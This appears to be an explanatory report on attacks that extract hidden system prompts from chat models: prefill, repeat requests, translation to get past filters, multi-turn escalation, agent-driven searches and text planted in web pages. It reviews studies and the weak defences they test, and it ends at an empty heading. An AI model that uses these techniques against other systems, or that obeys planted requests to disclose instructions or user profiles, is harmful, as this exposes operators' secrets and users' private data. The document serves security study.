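# Prefill and other attacks that extract system messages from chat models

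## How a chat model's reply is built and who can write into it

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. It works from more text than the messages and replies the user sees. The operator (the company or developer that runs the product) usually places instructions, called the system message or system prompt, before the conversation. The product may also add user-specific context, such as the user's profile, saved memories or records. Some models also write notes or reasoning before they answer, in a region called a scratchpad, which is not meant to be shown as the answer.

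An extraction attack tries to make a chat model reveal its hidden system prompt. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali et al., 2024) reports that people have extracted and published the system prompts of thousands of commercial tools, including Microsoft Bing and Notion's built-in assistant. This matters to operators because they often regard a well-made system prompt as intellectual property, and because it can contain private data. Some attackers use a prefill, which is text that someone other than the model writes at the start of the model's answer and that the model then continues. How much of a threat a prefill poses depends on who can write one.

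### Tokens and prediction

Before a language model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pape and colleagues write this as

$$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where the $x$'s are the tokens and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. The software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and repeats the step on the longer sequence. The whole reply comes out of this loop.

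Training follows the same pattern. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on a family of models, describes a first stage in which the developers convert a large multilingual collection of text into tokens and train the model to predict the next token. Later training on conversations teaches the model to behave like an assistant, but it still works by predicting the next token. The central point of Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library for running models, is that such a model continues a sequence of tokens with or without chat training.

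The sequence has a maximum length, called the context window. The model can draw only on the text inside the window and what its parameters retain from training. A developer who wants the model to use today's date or the customer's name has to put that information in the window.

### One conversation, one sequence

A developer normally sends a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. A chat template, the model's fixed format, turns the list into a single sequence. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the official description of that model's prompt format, shows every piece in a short example.

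The prompt begins with a token that marks its start. A header follows, made up of an opening token, the word "system", and a closing token. The system message then gives a knowledge cut-off of December 2023 and a current date of 23 July 2024, and tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. An end-of-turn token closes the message. A second header, with the word "user", precedes a question about the capital of France and another end-of-turn token. The prompt ends with a third header, which contains the word "assistant".

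The model starts writing here, and its first predicted token becomes the first token of the answer. It keeps adding tokens until it produces an end-of-turn token, and the software then stops the loop. The three messages now form one continuous sequence of tokens, and the part after the last header is the assistant turn. Hugging Face warns that without that header, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

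The headers are role markers, which show whether the system, the user, the assistant or a tool is speaking. They use special tokens, reserved entries in the vocabulary that ordinary text should not be able to produce. According to OpenAI's guide to "harmony", the template for its open-weight gpt-oss models, token 200006 begins a message, 200008 separates the header from the content, and 200007 ends the message. If a user types the characters that stand for token 200006, the software should encode them as ordinary tokens. If it produces the special token instead, the user can forge a role marker.

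Pape and colleagues use $\mathbf{s}$ for the system prompt and $\mathbf{u}$ for whatever the user types. Together these make up the full prompt, and $M_\theta(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{u})$ stands for the model's answer to it. The model receives both parts as one input and can draw on all of it. If the user in Meta's example asks for the date, the right answer is a few dozen tokens back in the system message, where the operator put it for the model to use. A product might also add user-specific context, such as the customer's name and city, to the system message or send it under the user role. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data that the model needs.

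Llama 3.1 has four roles and harmony has five, and neither set includes a marker for "use this but do not repeat it". Harmony does rank its roles, so that a developer's instruction prevails over a user's when the two conflict. That ranking concerns authority, though, and an operator who wants secrecy still has to ask for it in words, train the model for it or filter what comes out. (Labels vary between templates. In harmony the operator's instructions go under the role "developer", while the role "system" covers such things as the model's identity, the date and the amount of reasoning. The first is what "system message" ordinarily means.)

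The model's scratchpad is also part of this sequence. Harmony gives each assistant message a channel. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for the sum of two and two first notes on the "analysis" channel that this is simple arithmetic, then gives the answer on the "final" channel. The same loop produces both messages, and the product's software reads the channel labels and shows the user only the final one. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the raw reasoning from their users, partly because it could reveal rules from the instructions. Anthropic once documented a looser arrangement, in which its model Claude wrapped its reasoning in ordinary text tags. Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* warned that the tag's name might change and advised developers to handle the reasoning like any other text from the assistant.

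### What people use prefill for

Prefill began as a convenience for programmers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* defines it as text that the caller, whoever sends requests to the model through its programming interface (API), puts in an assistant message at the end of the message list. The model continues the text, and the API returns only the continuation. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers three options. The prefill starts the answer and ends with an opening bracket, and the caller limits the reply to one token. The API returns the letter C, which a program can use directly instead of having to find it in a longer reply.

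Most ordinary uses are of this kind. Programs often need JSON, a text format for structured data. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended a single opening brace as the prefill, so that the model skips its introduction and writes the object. Hugging Face's example supplies the brace and the first field name. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* opens a block of Python code and stops the reply at the end of the block, which leaves no room for explanations. Anthropic's guide also used a character's name in brackets to keep the model in character during long role-play. Huawei Cloud lists code completion, story writing and e-mail replies among the uses of its version.

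Prefilling changes very little in how the sequence is built. The template writes the assistant header, then the prefill, and leaves off the end-of-turn token. Raschka points out in *Why prompt templates matter* that the software has to distinguish starting a new assistant turn from continuing the current one, and Hugging Face's library returns an error if a caller requests both at once. Nothing in the finished sequence records who wrote the opening words. They appear where the model's own words would, and the model predicts what comes next based on them, so a suitable opening can also change whether the model discloses something.

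Some interfaces also let the caller prefill the model's reasoning. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a field for supplying the reasoning text of the last assistant message. Hugging Face's library can prefill the reasoning of models that keep it in a separate field, so that the model continues reasoning from the supplied text. Anthropic, by contrast, accepts a prefill only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models. The replacements it suggests include instructions in the system prompt, which it acknowledges don't guarantee how a response starts.

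### Who can write where

| Writer | Ordinary access | Access to the assistant turn |
|---|---|---|
| End user of a chat product | The content of user messages | Only if the product forwards assistant-role text or lets users edit earlier replies |
| Developer who calls the API | System message, user messages, tool results | Earlier replies, where the caller sends the history; the start of the new reply, where the API accepts a prefill |
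| Owner of an open-weight model | Every token, special tokens and template included | Complete, scratchpad included |
| Author of a web page or file | Text inside a tool result or a user message | None directly |
| Vendor that hosts the model | Text of its own, added to the developer's | Decides what others may write there |

The end user has the least control. The application sets the role of each message, as OpenAI (2024) specifies, so whatever a person types into a chat box arrives as the content of a user message. Developers have much more control. By default, Anthropic's API keeps no record of the conversation between requests, so the caller sends the whole history each time and can include earlier assistant messages that Claude didn't write. No provider controls access to a downloaded open-weight model, so whoever runs it can rewrite the template itself.

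A web page's author can also add text to the sequence, perhaps without knowing that the conversation exists. In one of Meta's worked examples, the model calls Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator, to solve an equation. The surrounding software pastes the result under a tool header, adds a new assistant header, and runs the model again on the full sequence of system message, question, call and result. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists a tool that fetches the full content of web pages and PDF files, so a page author's text can end up in the same window as the operator's instructions. The author can plant a request for the model to read but cannot begin the model's reply, and learns nothing from that reply unless the model has a way to send text out.

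Vendors also write into the sequence. OpenAI reserves a separate role for messages it adds (OpenAI, 2024). When a developer gives Claude tools, Anthropic automatically includes its own system prompt, which is 286 tokens long for Claude Opus 5.5 in the default setting. Anthropic earlier described constructing a single prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's system prompt.

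### When a prefill can reveal a secret

Developers can write a prefill most easily, but a developer who wrote the system message already knows what it says. Extracting it can still be informative about the model, because the developer can check the copy against the original word for word, but it reveals no one's secret. Prefill threatens confidentiality only when someone who has not seen the system message can write into the assistant turn, which happens in a few situations.

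Users can write a prefill if a product forwards their assistant-role text to the model. For example, a small web application might accept a list of messages from the user's browser, put its own system message in front and pass everything on. A user who changes the list before it leaves the browser can make the last message an assistant message. Hugging Face's standard text-generation pipeline treats a final assistant message as a prefill and continues it by default, so this works even if the developer has not enabled anything. The safe course is for the application to set the roles itself.

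Hidden text from the vendor is another possible target for extraction, and here the developer is the outsider. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, described a case in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (August 2025). He asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the current date through the API, without a system message of his own, and it answered correctly. When he added an instruction to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his instruction had not replaced whatever supplied the date. He complained that as a paying developer he wanted to know everything that went into the model. The case shows that an API caller can face text somebody else wrote, though Willison did not use a prefill. A prefill can reach such text only if the same API accepts prefills. Anthropic adds a tool prompt to Claude Opus 5.5, but that model rejects prefills. Claude Opus 4.1 gets a tool prompt of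 313 tokens and, where it is still available, belongs to the generation that accepts prefills.

Finally, callers can edit the stored history of a conversation. Claude's reasoning reaches API callers as encrypted blocks, which they send back with the next request so that the model can use its earlier thinking. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user who edited the conversation before such a block could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. For some models and accounts, the API now checks that everything before the block is unchanged. As with a prefill, the caller controls text that the model takes as the record of the conversation, while part of that record is hidden from the caller. An edited history is not strictly a prefill, however, because the changed text is not at the start of the new reply.

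### Where apparently leaked text comes from

When a model prints instructions and labels them as its system message, the text may be in the context window, in which case the leak is real. The text may also come from training, since system messages circulate on the web and a model that has learned one can reproduce it in a conversation that never contained it. Or the model may have made the text up. In its guide to tools, Anthropic says that Claude might fill in New York as the location when asked about the weather with no place mentioned. A model asked for a system message that doesn't exist may likewise invent a plausible one.

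Willison's case shows how hard the three can be to separate. The date is solid evidence that the model was drawing on its context, because training data could not have supplied that day's date and a lucky guess is improbable. The longer text he published is less certain, because another user, Tommy Hughes, had extracted it and Willison could not confirm it. It contained an oddly named setting, "oververbosity", with a value of 3 out of 10. When Willison asked GPT-5 about that setting in a separate request, without giving the number, the model answered that it was at about 3. He also found on the code-sharing site GitHub that similar text had leaked from ChatGPT before, and he took this as a reason to trust the new version.

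The matching number is decent evidence, though one value out of ten could match by chance. The earlier copies on GitHub make it more credible that OpenAI uses text of this kind, but if they were public before OpenAI collected the training data, GPT-5 could have learned the wording from them. A post in OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, gives a longer text for the later GPT-5.2 with the same "oververbosity" of 3. The same doubt applies to it, because the GPT-5 version was also public by then.

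If a repeated request returns the same wording in fresh conversations, that wording is less likely to be invented, but it could still be text memorised in training. Details that change from day to day or from user to user are better evidence, since training cannot supply them. For stronger evidence, an outsider needs the original text or confirmation from whoever wrote it.

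## Asking a model to repeat the text above the conversation

In a repeat request, a user asks a model to copy out text that appears earlier in its input. The request is an ordinary user message, so anyone who can type into a chat product can send one. The answer is hard to check because an outsider has no original to compare it with. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) avoided this problem by putting known texts where a system message would go, trying to extract them, and comparing the results with the originals.

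### Extraction with the answer in hand

The attacker in these experiments could send about a hundred queries, each in a new conversation, and saw only the replies. Zhang and colleagues wrote five queries by hand, all asking the model for the sentences of the conversation or for its instructions. Some began by asking the model to disregard what it had been told. Two ended with words that imitated the start of a helpful answer, and one contained an invented exchange in which the assistant refuses and the user asks again. They then had GPT-4 paraphrase the five into a hundred more. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

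The researchers took 500 of the secret texts from Unnatural Instructions, a collection of task instructions written largely by a language model. Another 200 were opening messages from ShareGPT, where people post their ChatGPT conversations. The other 153 came from a public list of role descriptions, such as one telling a model to act as a food critic. Only the role descriptions look much like the system messages of real products.

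They counted success in two ways. An exact match required every sentence of the prompt $p$ to appear in the attacker's guess $g$. An approximate match allowed small differences:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p, g)|}{|p|} \geq 0.9$$

LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The fraction is the share of the prompt's tokens that the attack recovered.

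By the approximate measure, all eleven models leaked most of their prompts. The average leak rate over the three sets ranged from 67.9% for Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to 95.2% for the largest Llama-2-chat model, with GPT-4 at 86.0%. Exact matches were rarer, at 63.3% for GPT-4. Llama-2-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all mark where the system message ends and the user's text begins, but this did not protect them. More capable models leaked slightly more, but the correlation between leak rate and score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was only 0.28.

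The figures show how readily models from 2023, now long out of date, copied their prompts when nobody had told them to keep the prompts secret.

### Judging an extraction when the prompt is unknown

A real attacker has to judge whether a reply was copied from the prompt or made up. Zhang and colleagues did this by checking how well the replies to many differently worded queries agreed. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt each reply contained, based on the other replies. The attacker keeps the reply with the highest estimate. When the estimate was above 90%, it was right more than 90% of the time on most of the models they plotted, and about 80% of the time on Alpaca-7B.

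The method performed well, but all 16,000 cases had a real prompt to find. It has not been tested on a model that has no system message and gives the same plausible description of itself each time.

The researchers also attacked four products available at the time: Bard, Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude 3. They asked for the instructions in another language and translated the replies back into English, which gets past a filter that looks for the English wording. The request failed on Bing Chat in English, but in Japanese it revealed the instructions, even though they contained a rule against discussing them.

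Zhang and colleagues could partly check the text they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, because a version of its system message was public. The extracted text closely matched that version, but it lacked three sentences and contained a new one, and the same differences appeared in several languages. The researchers inferred that Anthropic had changed the message in the days between publication and their test. All three missing sentences dealt with contested views or stereotyping, so a model that regularly skips sensitive passages could have produced the same gaps. The new sentence, about being unable to open links, is harder to explain that way and supports their inference. The extracted text also included the date 13 March 2024, which cannot have come from training.

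### Why a model copies its own instructions

Much of what people want from a chat model requires it to copy from its input, such as quoting a contract accurately, getting a customer's name right or returning a block of code with one line changed. A repeat request uses the same ability on text the operator would rather keep private.

Let the system message $\mathbf{s}$ consist of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be the request. The probability that the reply is a complete copy is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

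$$P(\text{copy}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(s_t \mid \mathbf{s}, \mathbf{u}, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

The first factor is usually the most uncertain, because the reply could just as well open with a refusal. Once the reply contains a few words of the system message, they match a single place in the input, and the text after that place is a very good prediction of what comes next in the reply. Each copied token lengthens the match, so a leak that begins with one phrase often continues. Copying a long text perfectly still requires very high accuracy on each token. At 99% per token, a 200-token message comes out complete only about 13% of the time, compared with 82% at 99.9%.

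An instruction not to reveal the system message makes the model less likely to repeat it, mostly by making the reply more likely to begin with a refusal. The instruction and the user's request are both text in the sequence, so which has more effect on the next token depends on training.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, looked for evidence of what happens inside the model. They first hypothesized that models leak prompts more when the wording is familiar. A model's perplexity on a text measures how badly it predicts that text, so familiar wording has low perplexity. In 748 cases on two small models, Phi-1.5B and Llama-2-7B, prompts with lower perplexity tended to leak more, although on Phi-1.5B most low-perplexity prompts also leaked little.

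The hypothesis does badly elsewhere in the same study. Descriptions of software functions, full of web addresses and generated keys, came back complete more often than plain English instructions of similar length. When Liang and colleagues had a model reword prompts to raise their perplexity, complete extraction from Llama-2 went up, from 37% to 59%. Rewording to lower perplexity also raised it, to 67%. They suggest that a model finds text written by a model familiar in any case, which may be right, but then perplexity isn't capturing the familiarity that matters. (They also report correlations of 0.89 and 0.92, but these compare the perplexity of the prompts with that of the recovered texts. An accurate copy has the same perplexity as its original, so a high figure is what one would expect.)

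Their other hypothesis concerns attention, the part of the network that lets each position draw on earlier ones. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of links. For head $h$ in layer $l$, Liang and colleagues calculated how strongly each token $x_t^{p_g}$ of the copy was linked to the same token $x_t^{p}$ in the prompt:

$$\alpha_{cur}^{(l,h)} = \prod_{t=1}^{N_p} \mathrm{Attn}^{(l,h)}(x_t^{p}, x_t^{p_g})^{1/N_p}$$

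This is a geometric mean over the $N_p$ tokens of the prompt, so a few links near zero greatly lower the score, and a head scores high only if it follows nearly all of the prompt. In successful extractions, eight to ten heads scored far above the rest. They were largely the same heads for different prompts, and plots of their attention showed a clean diagonal line from the prompt to the copy.

The attention patterns fit what researchers know of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. But the evidence comes from three successful and three failed extractions, and the failures contained no copying for a head to carry out. The comparison therefore shows how attention behaves during copying, but not why one request triggers it and another doesn't. Liang and colleagues mention removing the heads as a possible future defence. That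 would also settle whether the heads cause the leak, because if they do, removing them should stop it.

The evidence that orders compete is mostly behavioural. When Liang and colleagues added one sentence telling Llama-2 not to disclose the instructions, complete extraction fell from 37% to 29%. The drop is in the expected direction, but the reported spread was 16 points either way, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Bing Chat's different answers in English and Japanese show that a secrecy order can fail, but they don't show whether the order or a filter had blocked the English request.

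### What counts as a leak

Researchers score extractions in several ways, and whether an attack counts as successful can depend on the method. Suppose a shop's system message has four sentences of ten tokens each. The first three give the assistant's name, its tone and the opening hours, and the last contains a discount code. A repeat request returns the first three sentences word for word and in order, which is 30 of the 40 tokens.

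| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Do all four sentences appear? | No: failure |
| Substring match, 12 tokens | Is there a run of at least 12 copied tokens? | Yes, a run of 30: success |
| Token recall | 30 / 40 | 0.75: failure at a threshold of 0.9 |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning, as judged by a model | Depends on the words; perhaps 0.9, a success at a threshold of 0.7 |

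For semantic similarity, an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. If the two lists are $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and $b_1, \dots, b_m$, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The token count doesn't determine this number, so the 0.9 in the table is only an illustration.

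If every fourth token had been missing instead, recall would still be 0.75, but the longest run would be three tokens and the substring match would fail. The discount code stayed hidden, which matters most to the shop, but none of the four measures captures this. An operator with one real secret should search the replies for that secret.

The choice of measure can reverse a finding, such as whether longer prompts are better protected. In Liang and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, the attack copied the whole prompt less often as prompts grew longer, but it still recovered some run of 12 tokens nearly every time when prompts averaged 663 tokens.

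*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) objects to token-based measures more generally. Its example is an instruction to open a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. One candidate copies the wording but says the agent must refuse each step. Another states the right task in different words and format. ROUGE-L, a common score based on the longest common subsequence, gives the reversed instruction 84.00 out of 100 and the faithful one 27.27.

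They recommend comparing whole texts by meaning and add their own measure, structural keyword matching. It extracts the important terms from the true prompt, such as tool names, roles and constraints, and counts how many the attacker recovered. This is an improvement for long prompts full of tool definitions, but it measures recall, so it does not penalise additions. A copy that keeps "calendar" and "meetings" and inserts a refusal before each could still score well.

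### "Just Ask" and the claim of 41 out of 41

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an agent, a model that plans and acts over many steps, to search for requests that get models to disclose their system messages. The project started with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which disclosed its system message when asked. Its subagents, which handle parts of a job for it, refused at first, but disclosed theirs after the researchers told Claude Code to use extraction tactics on them. The five system messages totaled 6,973 tokens.

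The agent works from a menu of 28 techniques. Half need only one message: they ask for the instructions in an unusual format or in translation, claim some authority, or invite the model to reflect on its guidelines. The others spread the request over several turns, for example by starting with something harmless and asking for a little more each time. To pick the next technique $s$, the agent uses a standard rule called the upper confidence bound:

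$$\mathrm{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_s$ is the technique's success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, $N$ is the total number of attempts, and $c$ is set to $\sqrt{2}$. After ten attempts, a technique that worked in two of four tries scores about 1.57. One that failed in its only try scores about 2.15, so the agent tries it again. The researchers wrote the menu in advance, and it stays fixed. When they say the agent discovers strategies, they mean it learns which items and combinations work on a particular model.

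They report success on all 41 commercial models they tried through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. Of these, 33 revealed their system messages after a single request to reflect on their instructions, and the other eight took several turns.

The researchers counted an extraction as successful if the model's replies agreed with each other. They measured the similarity between replies to the same technique and between replies to different techniques, and required the average of the two to be at least 0.7. The success rate falls to 73.2% with a threshold of 0.8, and to 46.3% with a threshold of 0.85. The researchers acknowledge that where the true text is unknown, the score measures consistency and not accuracy.

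The larger problem is that the study does not establish that each of the 41 models had a hidden system message to find. A developer who uses an API normally supplies the system message, and there may be no other. A model without a hidden one would still have learned in training to describe itself as helpful and to decline illegal requests, and would say so fairly consistently. Much of the recovered material looks like this. Zheng and colleagues class only 2% of the extractions, one model's, as verbatim, and place 68% in their weakest class, which consists of a basic identity and generic guidelines. Eleven models named the wrong developer, which suggests they were repeating text from training rather than an operator's instructions. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 shared its principles but denied having a verbatim document.

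The results also contain a discrepancy. According to the caption to the full list, the researchers recorded agreement within one technique for two models and across techniques for 32, but the list gives both scores for all 41. MiniMax M2.1 has two scores in the list even though, according to the log, the researchers made a single extraction that needed no further validation.

The checks against known texts are more convincing. xAI had published the system message for its Grok models, and the extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to it. The extraction from one Claude Code subagent scored 0.94 against text that others had recovered from the program's files. Extractions from Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, programming tools with public source code, scored 0.87 and 0.67. The study also reports similarities of 0.62 to 0.68 to the true prompts of three closed products,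 Cursor, Perplexity and Copilot CLI, but its account of that test doesn't give the source of those prompts.

So repeat requests and their relatives do recover real system messages from current products. The number 41 adds little to that.

The case for using an agent is mixed as well. On four models with a known prompt of 1,168 tokens and three attempts each, Raccoon, a fixed catalogue of handwritten requests, averaged 0.84 and the agent averaged 0.76. The agent did better only on GPT-4o, the hardest of the four. The agent gains from more attempts. On Claude Sonnet 4, its score rose from 0.76 after three attempts to 0.89 after ten, while a plain request with no techniques stayed at 0.80 however often the researchers repeated it.

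### How much an order not to reveal helps

Zheng and colleagues also ran a controlled test of instructions that forbid disclosure. They gave four models known system messages under three conditions: no protection, one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, and a text of about 2,500 characters that lists the extraction techniques and tells the model to refuse when it recognises one. The scores measure how similar the extracted text is to the true message.

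| Model | No protection | Plain order | Attack-aware order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain order lowered the average similarity score by 6.0% and the attack-aware one by 18.4%. These figures are not the share of attacks that the orders stopped. The study reports no baseline score for a reply that reveals nothing about the system message. That baseline could be high, because the researchers built the test messages from what the models had said about themselves in the earlier experiment. If a model ignored its system message and described itself, its reply would probably resemble the "secret" quite closely. Without a baseline, the fact that every score stayed above 0.5 doesn't show that substantial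 information still leaks, though Zheng and colleagues take it as a sign that it does.

Results from Li and colleagues give concrete support for this doubt. They attacked six agents that operate a phone, a browser or a desktop by looking at the screen. A direct request recovered none of the structural keywords from any agent, yet the replies scored between 53 and 63 out of 100 for similarity in meaning. They used a different embedding model, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a reply can clearly score above 50 without recovering any of the keywords.

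They also tested a secrecy order on a GPT-4o chatbot. Against their own attack, EXTRAHERO, the order lowered similarity in meaning from 81.41 to 72.64 (about 11%) and keyword recovery from 49.90 to 14.60 (about 71%). Against a direct request, keyword recovery fell from 13.44 to 2.67. The order kept back most of the specific content, but an operator who saw only the similarity scores would conclude that it was nearly useless. The 6.0% in *Just Ask* may understate the effect of a plain order in the same way, although the models, attacks and wording all differed.

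Neither study supports treating such an order as secure. Li and colleagues did not design any of their attacks to get past a defence, and an attacker who knows about the order can adapt. Zhang and colleagues had already found that a filter on exact copies stopped their basic attack but failed with larger models when they asked the models for the text in altered form.

### When only the agent's actions are visible

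Many newer services give an attacker less to read than a chatbot does. An agent may reason at length and then show the user only a click or a few typed words. Li and colleagues write the visible output as

$$y = f(\mathcal{LLM}(x \mid \theta))$$

where $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the system message and $f$ whatever the product does to the model's text before anyone sees it. For a simple chatbot, $f$ changes nothing. For an agent it discards most of the text. System messages have also grown, from a short role description to thousands of tokens of tool definitions and rules. Li and colleagues tested an earlier attack on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, and its scores fell as the prompts became longer and more structured.

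EXTRAHERO requests a long prompt one part at a time, starting from a template of what such prompts usually contain. It bases each new query on the gaps between the last reply and the template, and stops when replies contain few new words. In the tests on agents, the requests appeared as visible text on a web page, and the agent typed its answer there.

The attack recovered 77% of the structural keywords from MobileAgent, which operates a phone, but 4% from SeeAct, which browses the web and has very long tool descriptions. It recovered between 17% and 35% from the other four agents. The recovered text scored at least 78 out of 100 for similarity in meaning on all six, so the attacker usually learns what the agent is for and roughly how it works but misses much of the detail. On the chatbot, EXTRAHERO recovered 31% of the keywords on average, compared with 20% for the best older method.

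Li and colleagues also measured whether an extracted prompt helps with a later attack. Text planted to hijack the chatbot worked 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with one extracted by EXTRAHERO. However, the wording of the planted text also differed between the two. Another extraction method recovered almost no keywords but still raised the rate to 41%, so the change in wording probably accounts for part of the gain.

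### ChatGPT's memory profile

The text above a conversation can include details from the user's past chats as well as the operator's instructions. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) noticed the effect when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and got one with a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives. ChatGPT explained that he had mentioned the town before.

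Willison cites an investigation by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, which suggested that ChatGPT keeps a written summary of past conversations and inserts it into the context of every new chat. Willison had assumed that ChatGPT searched his old conversations when it needed them. If the summary is in the context, asking ChatGPT to repeat that text should reveal it. Willison used a request shared by another user, Wyatt Walls, which named the summary's headings and asked for everything under them word for word.

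The reply described his programming interests, his habit of checking figures and his fondness for pelicans. A final section listed his device and app version, the age of his account in weeks, the local hour, the average length of his messages and the share of his chats with each model. It also listed 30 of his last 121 messages as good interaction quality and nine as bad.

Willison recognised the interests as his own, and details this personal are strong evidence that the model copied them from its context. They are weaker evidence that the copy was complete, because he had no original to compare it with and a model can omit a passage without any sign that it has.

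Willison saw the leak as transparency, because the profile was about him and affected every answer he got, but he could no longer browse it and delete entries the way he could with the older memory notes. He contrasts this with Claude, whose memory he found works through tool calls that the user can see as they happen. For OpenAI, the reply exposed internal details, such as the quality ratings, that its interface didn't show.

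The request becomes a breach when the answer reaches someone other than the person it describes. Someone who picks up an unlocked phone could send one message and get a summary of years of conversations that would take days to read. A support assistant could load one customer's record and repeat it to another, or text planted in a web page could get an agent to copy the user's profile and send it out. The model does the same thing in each case, so it can't reliably use the wording of the request to distinguish them. The product has to control whose data enters the context and where the replies can go.

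OpenAI later added a more direct route, a summary page where users can view and correct what ChatGPT remembers about them, sorted into categories such as work and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. But according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI admits users can't see all of it. If so, a repeat request may reveal details the page leaves out, though the user couldn't tell whether the reply was complete.

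## Starting the model's answer to bring out hidden facts

When asked to repeat its system message, a model often begins its reply with a refusal. A caller who can write a prefill supplies those first words instead. Most experiments with this method look for hidden facts rather than exact wording, such as the gender a model assumes its user to have, or a goal that it must conceal according to its system message. The researchers planted these facts or collected them beforehand, so they could check the model's answers against them.

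### What a fixed opening changes

Let $x$ be everything the model reads before its reply begins, including the system message and the user's question. Without a prefill, the first token of the reply, $y_1$, comes from the distribution

$$P(y_1 \mid x)$$

A prefill fixes the first $k$ tokens. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the fixed tokens as $\hat{y}_{1:k}$. The first token that the model itself contributes then comes from

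$$P(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The model's parameters are unchanged, and $x$ still contains the system message, along with any instruction to keep it secret. But the model now predicts how a reply with this particular beginning would continue, rather than how a reply to the question would begin.

An invented example shows how much the opening of a reply can matter. A shop's system message names its supplier, Brandt, and tells the model to keep the name confidential. When a user asks who the supplier is, the model declines from the first word in 94% of replies. For simplicity, assume the other 6% all open with "Our supplier is". After that opening, the model continues with "Brandt" 80% of the time, with something vague such as "a local firm" 15% of the time, and with "confidential" 5% of the time.

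| Invented example | Declines | Names Brandt | Stays vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefill | 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.943 | 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.048 | 0.06 × 0.15 = 0.009 |
| Prefill "Our supplier is" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The chance of a disclosure rises from about 5% to 80%, although the model has become no more willing to answer. If $a$ is the opening and $z$ is the secret, the probability that the model produces both is

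$$P(a, z \mid x) = P(a \mid x) \, P(z \mid x, a)$$

The prefill sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so it helps most with a model that rarely starts to answer but usually finishes once it has started. It adds almost nothing if the model would have opened that way anyway, or if "Brandt" is improbable even after "Our supplier is".

A prefill can likewise supply the uncertain first words when the aim is a word-for-word copy of the system message.

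### Why refusals depend on the first few words

Developers teach models to refuse partly by training them on example refusals, which usually open with the refusal itself. According to Struppek and colleagues, this training often makes refusal words highly probable right after a harmful request, but an opening that implies compliance makes those words less likely. They call this kind of alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) shallow, an idea they take from Qi and colleagues, who argue in their paper's title that safety alignment should be "more than just a few tokens deep".

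If the hypothesis is right, the model has had a lot of training in starting a refusal but very little in breaking off a reply it should not have started. Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested 50 open-weight models and found that prefills weakened refusals in every model family.

That result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it. A language model learns to continue text coherently long before it is trained to refuse, and in ordinary writing, a sentence that announces an answer is usually followed by one. A prefill might work through this general tendency even if the refusal training covered more than the opening of the answer. Both explanations could be true, since shallow training may just be training that never taught the model to resist this tendency, but it is hard to tell them apart by counting how often prefills succeed.

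Findings about refusals also may not carry over to secrets, so experiments have to test secrets directly. Models learn to decline harmful requests during training, whereas an operator's order to keep a system message confidential is often just another sentence in $x$.

### Three models with something to hide

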